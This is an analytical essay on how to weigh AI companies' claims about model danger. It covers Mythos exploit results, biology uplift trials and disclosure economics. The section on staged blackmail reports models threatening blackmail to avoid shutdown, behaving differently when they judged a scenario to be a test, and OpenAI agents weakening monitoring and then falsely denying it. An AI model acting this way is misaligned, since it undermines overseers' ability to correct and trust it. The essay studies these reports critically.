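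Anthropic's most striking figures were about exploits. Its older model, Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, while Mythos succeeded 181 times. When Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos took complete control of ten fully patched targets and Opus 4.6 of none. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the ability to develop exploits was one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

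Anthropic also said it had found thousands of severe flaws, but over 99% of what it had found was still unpatched, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. It instead published hashes, which are short codes computed from a document. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This stops a company from inventing its evidence afterwards, but readers must wait for the release to learn whether the flaw was serious.

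In April, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie called Anthropic's announcement a "highlight reel" in their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. Anthropic had reported that contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, but it had not reported how often the model's unfiltered output flagged code that was fine.

### How large the ability was

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the first detailed outside test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level puzzles, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model had solved any puzzle of that difficulty before April 2025.

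A puzzle tests one skill at a time, so AISI also used a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 65%. A bigger limitation is that the network had no active defenders and lacked common defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access, but could not say how it would do against a well-defended one. AISI also tested a network, while Anthropic's announcement was about browsers and operating systems, so the result supports Anthropic's general claim more than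 its Firefox figures.

AISI's test may also have made the model look weaker than it was. Mythos was still improving when each attempt reached its limit of 100 million tokens. In May, AISI tested a newer version, which finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it also finished a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never finished that simulation. The increase on the first attack could be luck, but Anthropic's partners were using the newer version, so an assessor who relied on the April results would probably have underestimated the model in use.

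*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building. It fitted a trend to models since early 2025 and found Mythos about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Even this estimate used some scores that developers reported themselves, and one of the four tests behind much of the jump was Anthropic's test of attacks on programs that handle cryptocurrency. The others were AISI's simulations and two benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so the finding does not depend on Anthropic alone.

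The seven-month figure is compatible with the increase from 2 exploits to 181, because a moderate gain in reliability at each step can produce a hundredfold gain in finished exploits. If an exploit takes ten steps that must all work, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time will succeed in about 0.6% of attempts (0.6^10), while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in about 60%. Anthropic was right that the jump in exploit-building was large. The Firefox comparison was a fair sign of the jump's practical effect but a poor measure of how far ahead of other developers Anthropic was.

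The gain in finding flaws is less certain. The best models had nearly maxed out every public benchmark Epoch AI knew of for this skill, so it instead counted severe flaws recorded for 21 organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and companies that search harder will find more flaws with any good tool.

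XBOW, which sells automated security testing, compared the models more directly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both could read the source code. It was weaker at judging whether a flaw mattered in practice. XBOW's chart put the odds of success at about 11 to 1 for Mythos (about 92%) and 7.5 to 1 for GPT-5.5 (about 88%). XBOW called Mythos "a major advance" but said giving GPT-5.5 more time was often as good or better, and cheaper.

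Early users also partly answered Schneier's question about false alarms. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found 75 bugs using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. About 30% of the reports were false alarms, though the rate fell as the company gave the models more information about its systems. Axios found that the models worked best with experienced researchers, whereas Anthropic had emphasised that its engineers, with no formal security training, could ask for an exploit in the evening and have one by morning. Both can be true, since running an exploit shows whether it works, but someone has to check a long list of possible flaws.

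### Whether other models could do the same

Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos depended on others not having an equivalent model. AISLE, a company that sells AI-based security tools, challenged this within days. Its researcher Stanislav Fort gave eight small, cheap models the code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, one in each of the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD, and reported the results in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, which gave attackers full control of a machine. Only one fully explained the subtler, 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, although the prompt told the models which kind of arithmetic error to consider.

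Recognising a flaw in a short passage of code is much easier than finding it in a whole program. Fort acknowledged that his models had not searched complete programs or built working exploits. He argued that well-designed software could search the program and pass suspicious sections to a cheap model.

How well that works depends on how often the models raise false alarms. When Fort's team gave six models the repaired FreeBSD code, three runs each, the models wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them dangerously flawed, and a model catches all ten but also flags half of the safe ones. Someone must then read about 5,000 reports to find the ten real flaws. If the model flagged only 1% of the safe functions, they would have to read about 110.

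GPT-OSS-120b, the small model that fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, also made no mistakes on the repaired code. So AISLE showed that at least one freely available model could do much of the analysis, but that model failed an easier exercise involving harmless code. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, ran a harder test. It gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files containing the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw. AISLE's experiment is therefore weak evidence that cheap models could have replaced Mythos.

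OpenAI's models are better evidence against the claim that Mythos is unique. GPT-5.5 finished AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos. Some early comparisons used that weaker version, and others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the top, which helps explain why many people thought the two were equal. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos got as far as running its own code on at least 16 flaws, while GPT-5.5 did so on one or two.

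For a few months, Mythos was well ahead at building exploits and probably somewhat ahead at finding flaws. In June, Schneier flatly denied in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. XBOW's results make that hard to defend, though he was right that many press reports had accepted Anthropic's word. Anthropic expected the lead to be short. Logan Graham, who led its testing, said that within a year Mythos would probably look "quite dumb" beside newer models.

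### Curl, a hard place to find flaws

The most quoted evidence against Mythos comes from curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In May 2026, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a report from a Mythos scan that listed five "confirmed" security flaws. After hours of checking, his team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing", though he added that Mythos might do better on other programs.

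Curl was an unusually hard test because other AI tools, including AISLE's, had already led to between two and three hundred bug fixes there in less than a year, so the easiest flaws were gone. In Firefox, by contrast, Mozilla credited Mythos with 271 of the 423 security bugs it fixed in April. But Mythos did not find everything in curl. By November, the project had confirmed 81 security flaws in 2026. Some were found before the Mythos scan, but the scan missed any that were already in the code and turned up afterwards. Somebody else ran the scan for Stenberg, and a longer search might have found more.

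In November, Anthropic's new scanning service sent curl's maintainers 45 supposed security flaws. Anthropic does not say exactly which model the service uses. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were real bugs with no security importance, three were not bugs, and for the remaining one, the proposed fix would have created the reported weakness.

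On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives a "true positive" rate of 94.2%, which includes real bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. Similarly, 41 of the 45 reports to curl (91%) described a real problem, but only 11% of the 45 were security flaws. Anthropic's rate also covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had reviewed, about a sixth of the total. An assessor who took 94.2% as the share of findings that attackers could use would overestimate the danger considerably.

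### What followed

By early November, outsiders could follow some of the flaws Anthropic had reported. The table uses Anthropic's counts. The security site Openwall (2026) quoted the May counts, and the November counts come from the dashboard.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
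| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had patched a larger share by November, but the backlog had nearly tripled. Outside firms had not checked 3,225 of the 5,087 reports before Anthropic sent them, so the backlog surely includes some false alarms.

The security company VulnCheck presented the results much more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, a rate of about 0.6%. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, repeated the count and noted that Anthropic had not responded by publication.

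Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traced the disagreement to two ways of counting fixes. The 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public register, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers later released a fix. Most of the 37,966 are candidates that no person has checked and Anthropic has not reported, so their maintainers could hardly have fixed them in response. The 12% rate better measures what happens after a report. VulnCheck sells data on security flaws and Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning project, so neither is neutral, but anyone can check their arithmetic against the dashboard.

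A low repair rate does not show that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, because leaving real and severe flaws open makes attacks easier. The evidence on severity, which matters more, does point to exaggeration. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings of the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If that ratio held throughout, maintainers would rate about 560 severe for every thousand that Claude did. That is still a lot of severe flaws, but Claude and the maintainers agreed far less than Claude and Anthropic's contractors, whose ratings Anthropic reported in April as matching almost perfectly.

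VulnCheck knew of attacks on two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, or 0.45%. For all flaws recorded in 2026, it puts the share near 1.4%, as Clubic reported in November. At that rate, attackers would have exploited about six of the 442. The numbers are small, so chance may explain some of the difference, and attackers have had less time to use the newest flaws.

VulnCheck treats this as evidence against the "danger narrative", but Anthropic disclosed the 442 flaws so that people could fix them, while its warning was about attackers using such a model to find unreported flaws. If restricting access worked, few attacks would follow even if the warning had been correct. The events of autumn 2026 do not settle the question either. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) mentions recent outages and cyberattacks in the United States and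 elsewhere, but an assessor cannot count them for or against the warning until investigators establish what part AI played.

Anthropic was right about how much better Mythos was at building exploits, and its claim that the model was ahead was true for a short time. Anthropic overstated how severe many of the flaws were, and its prediction that unrestricted access would cause serious harm remains untested. An assessor who discounted the whole warning by half because it sounded like marketing would have underestimated the model's ability and still not known what to expect from its release.

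### Help for novices in biology

Companies have been more tentative about biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI added protections in 2025 as a precaution, because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make such weapons. This is a weak claim. It could be true even if the chance of real help were small, and a trial that finds no effect cannot refute it.

Anthropic had some evidence of its own from a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon and experts graded them. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. The trial did not test whether people could carry out their plans in a laboratory.

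*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a 2026 paper from the research organisation Active Site, describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet with AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

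This was a much better test of the fear about novices than a written exam, but too few people succeeded in either group to reveal a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about one time in four. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have slightly reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them.

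Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based tasks. In another 2026 trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, people answered difficult biology questions, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. The two results are consistent if novices struggle mainly with hands-on work, such as keeping cells alive, rather than with finding out what to do. They also suggest that an assessor who relied on benchmark scores alone would overestimate how much a model helps in the laboratory.

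Active Site ran its trial between June and August 2025, so by December 2026 the models it tested were about a year and a half old. Anyone who took the companies' statements to mean that those models greatly helped novices probably overestimated the risk. But the trial cannot show that newer models are equally unhelpful, and it did not include people with laboratory training, who might benefit more from good advice.

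### Staged blackmail and real break-ins

In an experiment Anthropic published in June 2025, a model working for a fictional company read emails revealing that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Anthropic said it had deliberately left the models few other options and knew of no such case in real use.

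In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at AISI, criticised research of this kind by comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers then were impressed by anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee apparently inventing a phrase, but closer study of a famous chimpanzee, Nim, showed that he often copied his trainers. Summerfield and colleagues argued that researchers studying "scheming" in AI likewise rely too much on striking examples, often lack proper comparison conditions, and describe models as wanting or pretending without a theory of what that would mean.

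Their criticism applies to how people read the blackmail figures. The 96% figure comes from one scenario that its designers adjusted until it produced a conflict, so it cannot be used to estimate how often models behave this way at work. The threat alone also does not establish that the model had a lasting wish to survive, because the model might have been continuing a story whose details all pointed towards blackmail. Researchers could test this by changing one detail at a time, such as removing the planned shutdown, and measuring how the model's behavior changes.

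But an artificial test can also make a model look safer. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the scenario was real, the model used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real and 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested. What a model writes about a situation may not drive its behaviour, but the gap is a reason not to assume that every staged result exaggerates the danger.

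The break-ins of 2026 show that models sometimes take harmful, unauthorised actions outside experiments contrived to provoke them. They do less to support the blackmail story, because Anthropic's models were recklessly pursuing tasks people had given them, with no sign of concealment. In October, however, ABC News reported that OpenAI agents had weakened the company's monitoring and that one had then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

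The real cases also give a better sense of frequency. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching billions of agent runs, while the staged test produced blackmail in nearly every run. The known incidents are a minimum, but an assessor who treated 96% as the rate in ordinary use would vastly overestimate it. Still, dismissing the staged tests altogether would have left assessors less prepared for agents that ignore limits while doing their jobs.

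### Dangers that nobody announced

Four cases are too few to show how often companies exaggerate danger, and they are a biased sample because they are famous. People remember GPT-2 partly because the feared harm did not arrive, and security researchers examined Mythos closely because Anthropic had made a remarkable claim. Outsiders don't test a typical system card warning as closely. The testers were also a selected group, since Anthropic decided who could use Mythos. It gave access to AISI and XBOW, while AISLE had to test other companies' models.

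These cases also leave out models whose developers gave no warning, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2. If CAISI had not tested the model's cyberattack capabilities, an assessor relying on Z.ai's announcement could have recorded no danger.

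## What a statement from an interested company is worth as evidence

Assessors usually hear a company's claim about a model before anyone outside has tested it, and they have to decide how far the claim should change their estimate of the model's risk. They can measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a statement is if its content is true than if it is false. If a company would call a dangerous model dangerous 90% of the time and a harmless model dangerous 10% of the time, the ratio is 9.

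The ratio applies to odds:

odds after the statement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 20% probability means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25 ÷ 3.25, or about 69%.

### The same claim from three kinds of company

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. The company has tested the model and says either that the model has the ability or that it doesn't. The table compares a candid company with one that benefits from alarm and one that benefits from calm. The percentages are invented. Even the candid company is sometimes wrong, because its tests are imperfect.

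| Company | Says "dangerous" when true | Says "dangerous" when false | Likelihood ratio of a danger claim | Estimate after a danger claim | Estimate after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% | 3% |
| Gains from alarm | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 28% | 3% |
| Gains from calm | 40% | 2% | 20 | 83% | 13% |
| Motive unknown | 75% | 24% | 3.1 | 44% | 8% |

The company that gains from alarm calls most of the harmless models dangerous, so its warning raises the estimated chance that a model is dangerous only to 28%. A warning from the company that gains from calm is stronger evidence than one from the candid company, because that company almost never raises a false alarm. A denial from the company that gains from alarm is about as convincing as one from the candid company. A denial from the company that gains from calm is much less convincing and leaves a 13% chance that the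 model is dangerous.

An assessor seldom knows which of these motives a company has. In the last row, the three motives are assumed to be equally likely, so the chances of hearing a danger claim are the averages of those in the rows above. Averaging the three final estimates instead would give 60%, which is wrong because companies that gain from alarm make more danger claims than the others. Hearing such a claim therefore raises the chance that the speaker gains from alarm, in this example from 33% to 65%.

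Doubt about a company's motive weakens its warning but does not make it worthless. A statement is worthless as evidence only if its ratio is 1, meaning the company would have said it just as often if it were false. A mixture of motives always gives a ratio between the lowest and highest of the separate ratios, here 1.6 and 20. If critics prove that a company profits from fear, the assessor therefore has a reason to lower the estimate from 44% to 28%, but not to return it to 20%. Going below 20% would make sense only if the company warned about harmless models more often than about dangerous ones.

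Warnings from the leading AI developers carry some information because these companies also sometimes call a model safe. Anthropic's verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro were both reassuring, if poorly supported. If a company called every new model dangerous, its warnings would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they would not be evidence of danger.

Vague wording lowers the ratio. A cautious company might say that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability for 80% of the models that have it and 50% of those that don't. The ratio is then only 1.6, so the statement would raise the probability that a model has the ability from 20% to about 29%, however candid the company is.

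Assessors who disagree about how likely a model is to be dangerous can still agree on how strong a company's statement is as evidence. If one assessor starts at 5% and another at 50%, a claim of danger with a likelihood ratio of 3.1 raises their estimates to about 14% and 76%. The remaining gap comes from their different starting estimates, so arguing about the company's motives will not close it.

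Nobody knows the real percentages for any developer. The best way to estimate them would be to compare many past claims with later outside tests, but few such comparisons exist.

### What to infer from silence

Companies often say nothing about a danger. In 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* explained why buyers should assume the worst of a seller who withholds verifiable facts. VoxEU gives the example of restaurants that can choose whether to reveal a hygiene grade. Those with an A will reveal it. Diners then know that a restaurant without a posted grade has a B at best, so the B restaurants reveal theirs to set themselves apart from the Cs, and so on down the grades.

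Suppose that each company knows its models' safety rating, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), that each rating is equally common, and that nobody can lie about it. If readers assume that a silent company has an average rating of 3, companies with a 4 or 5 will publish theirs. The silent companies now average 2, so those with a 3 publish as well. The rest average 1.5, so those with a 2 also publish, and only companies with a 1 have nothing to gain by publishing.

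If assessors could treat every unreported safety test as a failed one, AI developers would hurry to publish their results. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), the accounting scholar Ronald Dye identified one reason developers may stay silent instead. When readers cannot tell whether a company has the information, they cannot be sure that its silence hides bad news.

Suppose that half the companies in the example never tested their models, and that those models average 3, like the whole group. A company whose model rates 1 or 2 can now stay silent and pass for one that never tested. A reader who reasons correctly will expect a silent company's model to rate about 2.6, so companies with a 3 or more still do better by publishing. The reader is right on average, but the worst models look much safer than they are, and the typical untested model looks a little worse than it is.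 AI developers are in much the same position, since outsiders usually can't tell a skipped test from an unpublished one. A company could let them tell the difference by listing every test it ran, even if it kept some results private.

Publishing may also harm a company. Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that when it does, the company will sometimes withhold even fairly good news, so silence no longer implies the worst. A detailed test result can help a competitor or an attacker, so developers have a real reason to withhold it, but they can also use that reason as an excuse.

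Readers also need to know what the company wants them to believe. A developer will hide a high score on a hacking test if it wants to look safe, and a low score if it wants to look capable. Until CAISI tested GLM-5.2, Z.ai's silence about the model's hacking skills could therefore have meant that they were strong or that they were weak.

Finally, people are not as suspicious of silence as the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which one player learned a secret number and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. A second player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for being accurate, and the first player earned more when the guess was high. In theory, only the lowest number should stay secret. Players revealed high numbers but withheld low ones, and many guessers guessed too high when they heard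 nothing. On average, the players who kept quiet had accurately predicted how the guessers would behave.

Guessers did better when they could see the true number after each round, or when the researchers told them how often players with each number had kept quiet. Assessors rarely get either kind of help, and may never learn the results of an unpublished test. Professional assessors are probably warier than the people in a laboratory game, but they have had little chance to learn how wary they should be. If they trust silence about safety too much, they will underestimate the risk.

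### Silence about computing power

Silence can also make outsiders' estimates too high. Developers usually don't disclose how much compute they use to train a model. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute were typically too high. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. According to Faisal, Kaplan was repeating what another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, had revealed the same day.

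backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, started a discussion of the figures on the forum LessWrong. One participant, Vladimir Nesov, had earlier guessed that models in the Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 operations. He now thinks that most of them probably used less than a third of that. Some of the gap may come from the type of arithmetic he assumed, because chips can do more operations per second at lower precision. His revised guess cuts the amount of hardware by about half. He also pointed out that "most" models leaves room for the largest, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26.

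This error could arise without Anthropic saying anything false. Nesov had worked partly from what Anthropic would need to earn on each answer its models give, and nobody who knew the real figure corrected him.

The effect on assessed risk depends on the question. An assessor who used computing to measure a model's power would have overrated Claude, while one estimating how many other groups could build an equally dangerous model would have guessed too low, because more groups can afford a model that takes a third of the computing. backslashN drew that conclusion and called the figures bad news for proposed international agreements to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters. McCandlish made a similar point about regulation, saying that a threshold of 10^26 operations can miss capable models and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according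 to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

### Talk that costs nothing

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker and that nobody can check. An executive's estimate of the danger from a model that does not exist yet fits this definition almost exactly. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still convey information if the speaker and the listener want partly the same thing, but only in broad categories.

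Suppose danger runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and a company wants readers to believe that its model is 10 points more dangerous than it is. If readers took the company's figures literally, it would add 10. Readers would learn to subtract 10, the company would then add 20, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. Two messages can still be informative, "low" for anything under 30 and "high" for anything above. Readers told "low" will guess 15, the middle of that range, and those told "high" will guess 65. A company whose model is at exactly 30 would like readers to believe 40. Both guesses miss that by 25 points, so the company does not care which message it sends. It prefers "low" below 30 and "high" above 30, so it has no reason to lie.

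If the company wanted to exaggerate by only 5 points, readers could distinguish three categories, with boundaries near 13 and 47. If it wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, readers would learn nothing from its statements.

Assessors therefore have little reason to care whether an executive puts the chance of a future catastrophe at 15% or 20%, since both figures may mean only that the speaker is worried or wants to seem worried. The categories are also uneven. When the company wants to exaggerate by 10 points, "low" narrows the danger to a 30-point range of the scale, while "high" narrows it only to a 70-point range. A company that gains from alarm is therefore most informative when it says there is little to fear, as in the table of motives.

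### Actions that cost something

The economist Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that an action can be convincing where words are not, if people whose message is true lose less by taking it. Restricting a model may be such an action. Suppose holding a model back for three months costs $300 million in sales. If the model is dangerous, the delay also saves the company an expected $1 billion in lawsuits and bans, so waiting pays. If the model is harmless, the delay saves nothing, and waiting pays only if the publicity is worth more than $300 million.

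The dispute over whether Anthropic restricted Mythos as a marketing stunt is largely about how much the publicity was worth, which outsiders do not know. To settle it, they would also need to know how much Anthropic could have sold, because a company without the chips to serve many customers would give up less by waiting.

Even a large sacrifice by a company shows only that the company believes what it says. OpenAI probably held back GPT-2 in good faith, but it overestimated the immediate harm.

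OpenAI published perplexity figures that its competitors could use, and Mowshowitz thanked the company for sharing them "at a real cost to itself". Such data can also support conclusions that the company did not choose. METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The models' measured capabilities have not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

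American courts have long admitted some second-hand testimony when the original speaker was making a statement against interest, because people seldom harm themselves by saying things they don't believe. In the table of motives, a company that benefits when people are calm about AI makes a statement against interest when it says AI is dangerous, and that claim has the highest ratio.

An AI company's interest in making a statement is often hard to identify, because the same announcement reaches customers, investors, job applicants, regulators and people who may later sue. A claim that a model is very good at hacking may attract security teams and investors, alarm a regulator, and help a plaintiff prove that the company knew of the danger. Anthropic's warning about Mythos brought the company publicity and may also have led to the June shutdown.

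Anthropic's disclosure about computing is just as hard to classify. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the figures would hurt the company competitively. According to IT之家, he also defended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 operations, although he expected it to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. This is a concession to regulators, but the claim of efficiency also appeals to investors. The statement therefore deserves more credit than a plain advertisement but less than an admission with no commercial benefit.

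An admission is easier to judge when the fault does not make the model look impressive, as with OpenAI's admission about Astra's written reasoning. Timing also matters, because a company loses little by admitting facts that somebody else has already exposed, as outside researchers did with the German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents edited.

### What penalties add

A legal penalty gives a company a reason to avoid false statements, even if they would otherwise have no consequences for it. California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Large developers also must not misstate how well they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million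 per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to send the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), written by lawyers at the firm Cooley, says the Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements in these documents.

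To see what a penalty can do to the value of a statement, take the company that gains from calm. Without a penalty, it denied the danger of 60% of its dangerous models. Suppose that fear of a penalty makes it more careful, so that it behaves as follows (again with invented numbers):

| What the company does | If the model is dangerous | If the model is harmless | Estimate afterwards, starting from 20% |
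|---|---|---|---|
| Says the model is dangerous | 40% | 2% | 83% |
| Says nothing | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Denies the danger | 20% | 88% | 5% |

The company's denial is now better evidence, because it lowers the estimate to 5% instead of 13%. Its silence should raise the estimate to 50%, but the laboratory experiments suggest that many readers would not react to it and would stay at 20%. That estimate is too low, though still closer to the truth than the 13% they would have reached after a false denial.

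The size of the penalty matters too. If a company has a 10% chance of being caught, a $1 million penalty has an expected cost of $100,000, which would hardly deter a developer with billions of dollars in revenue. Securities law is a bigger threat. If a scandal takes 2% off the share price of a company worth $500 billion, its shareholders lose $10 billion, and some of them will sue.

A case about self-driving cars shows how such a suit can use a company's own reports. In October 2023, a car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, although federal and state rules required it to report what had happened. When investors sued, the court compared the public account with the regulatory record and, in March 2025, let key claims go ahead. Pao and colleagues expect suits to use the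 incident reports that AI laws now require in the same way.

The court also treated precise and vague claims differently. Cruise had called its cars both "fully driverless" and "Level 4", a term with a technical definition. The court let investors sue over "Level 4" but not over "fully driverless", which it thought reasonable investors would take to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. Pao and colleagues advise companies to check their public statements for words such as "all" and "fully", and to prefer plain language that is harder to measure against a legal or industry definition. If developers follow this advice, the threat of penalties will lead them to drop some false claims, but also some true ones that were precise enough for an assessor to test.

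In October 2026, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. The commission reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. It is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it does not need a new AI law to act. It can compare what a company told customers about safety with what employees wrote to one another, which an outside assessor can seldom do. The investigation does not establish that either company deceived anyone.

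### What companies write when the law is watching

Companies listed in the United States must describe their most significant risks every year in a filing called a 10-K. False or incomplete filings can lead to government enforcement, private lawsuits and criminal charges. If legal penalties were enough to produce useful disclosures about AI, 10-Ks should contain them.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 of these filings. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Many of the passages were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business.

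The increase probably reflects legal caution as well as concern. Once a company has listed a risk, investors will find it harder to argue that nobody warned them, so companies have a reason to mention AI whether or not they expect trouble. If 90% of companies that face a serious AI risk list AI as a risk, and 75% of the others do too, the likelihood ratio is 1.2. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance that a company faced a serious AI risk should then raise that estimate to only 23% after seeing AI listed.

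British annual reports look much the same. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) found that 41.2% of the reports published in 2025 mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% did so substantively, by describing a specific mechanism along with concrete controls or targets. The 4.3% is approximate, because they used a language model to sort the passages and it agreed only moderately with a human reader on the finer categories. Just seven of the 9,821 reports in their collection disclosed harm that AI had already caused, and the reports don't show whether such harm was rare or companies did not disclose it.

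In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the annual reports and other public documents of a sample of 200 of the world's largest companies. Most of these companies use AI without developing it, but the study also looked separately at developers of general-purpose AI. Of those developers, 85% acknowledged that AI can discriminate, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Almost no company, developer or not, acknowledged dangerous capabilities or a race to deploy AI at the expense of safety, although a panel of 272 experts had ranked both among the most severe risks.

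These findings do not fit the idea that the whole industry advertises catastrophic risks. But the sample included only publicly traded companies, so it left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which have issued many of the best-known warnings. Whether a company acknowledges a risk also does not show whether it manages that risk.

Earlier research on climate change and cybersecurity disclosures gives another reason to expect understatement. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that companies often played down both subjects in their filings until regulators demanded more. A general ban on false statements does not specify what a company must disclose. New guidance on cybersecurity led companies to write more about it, but researchers still disagree about whether the disclosures improved.

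### Whether companies have much reason to mislead

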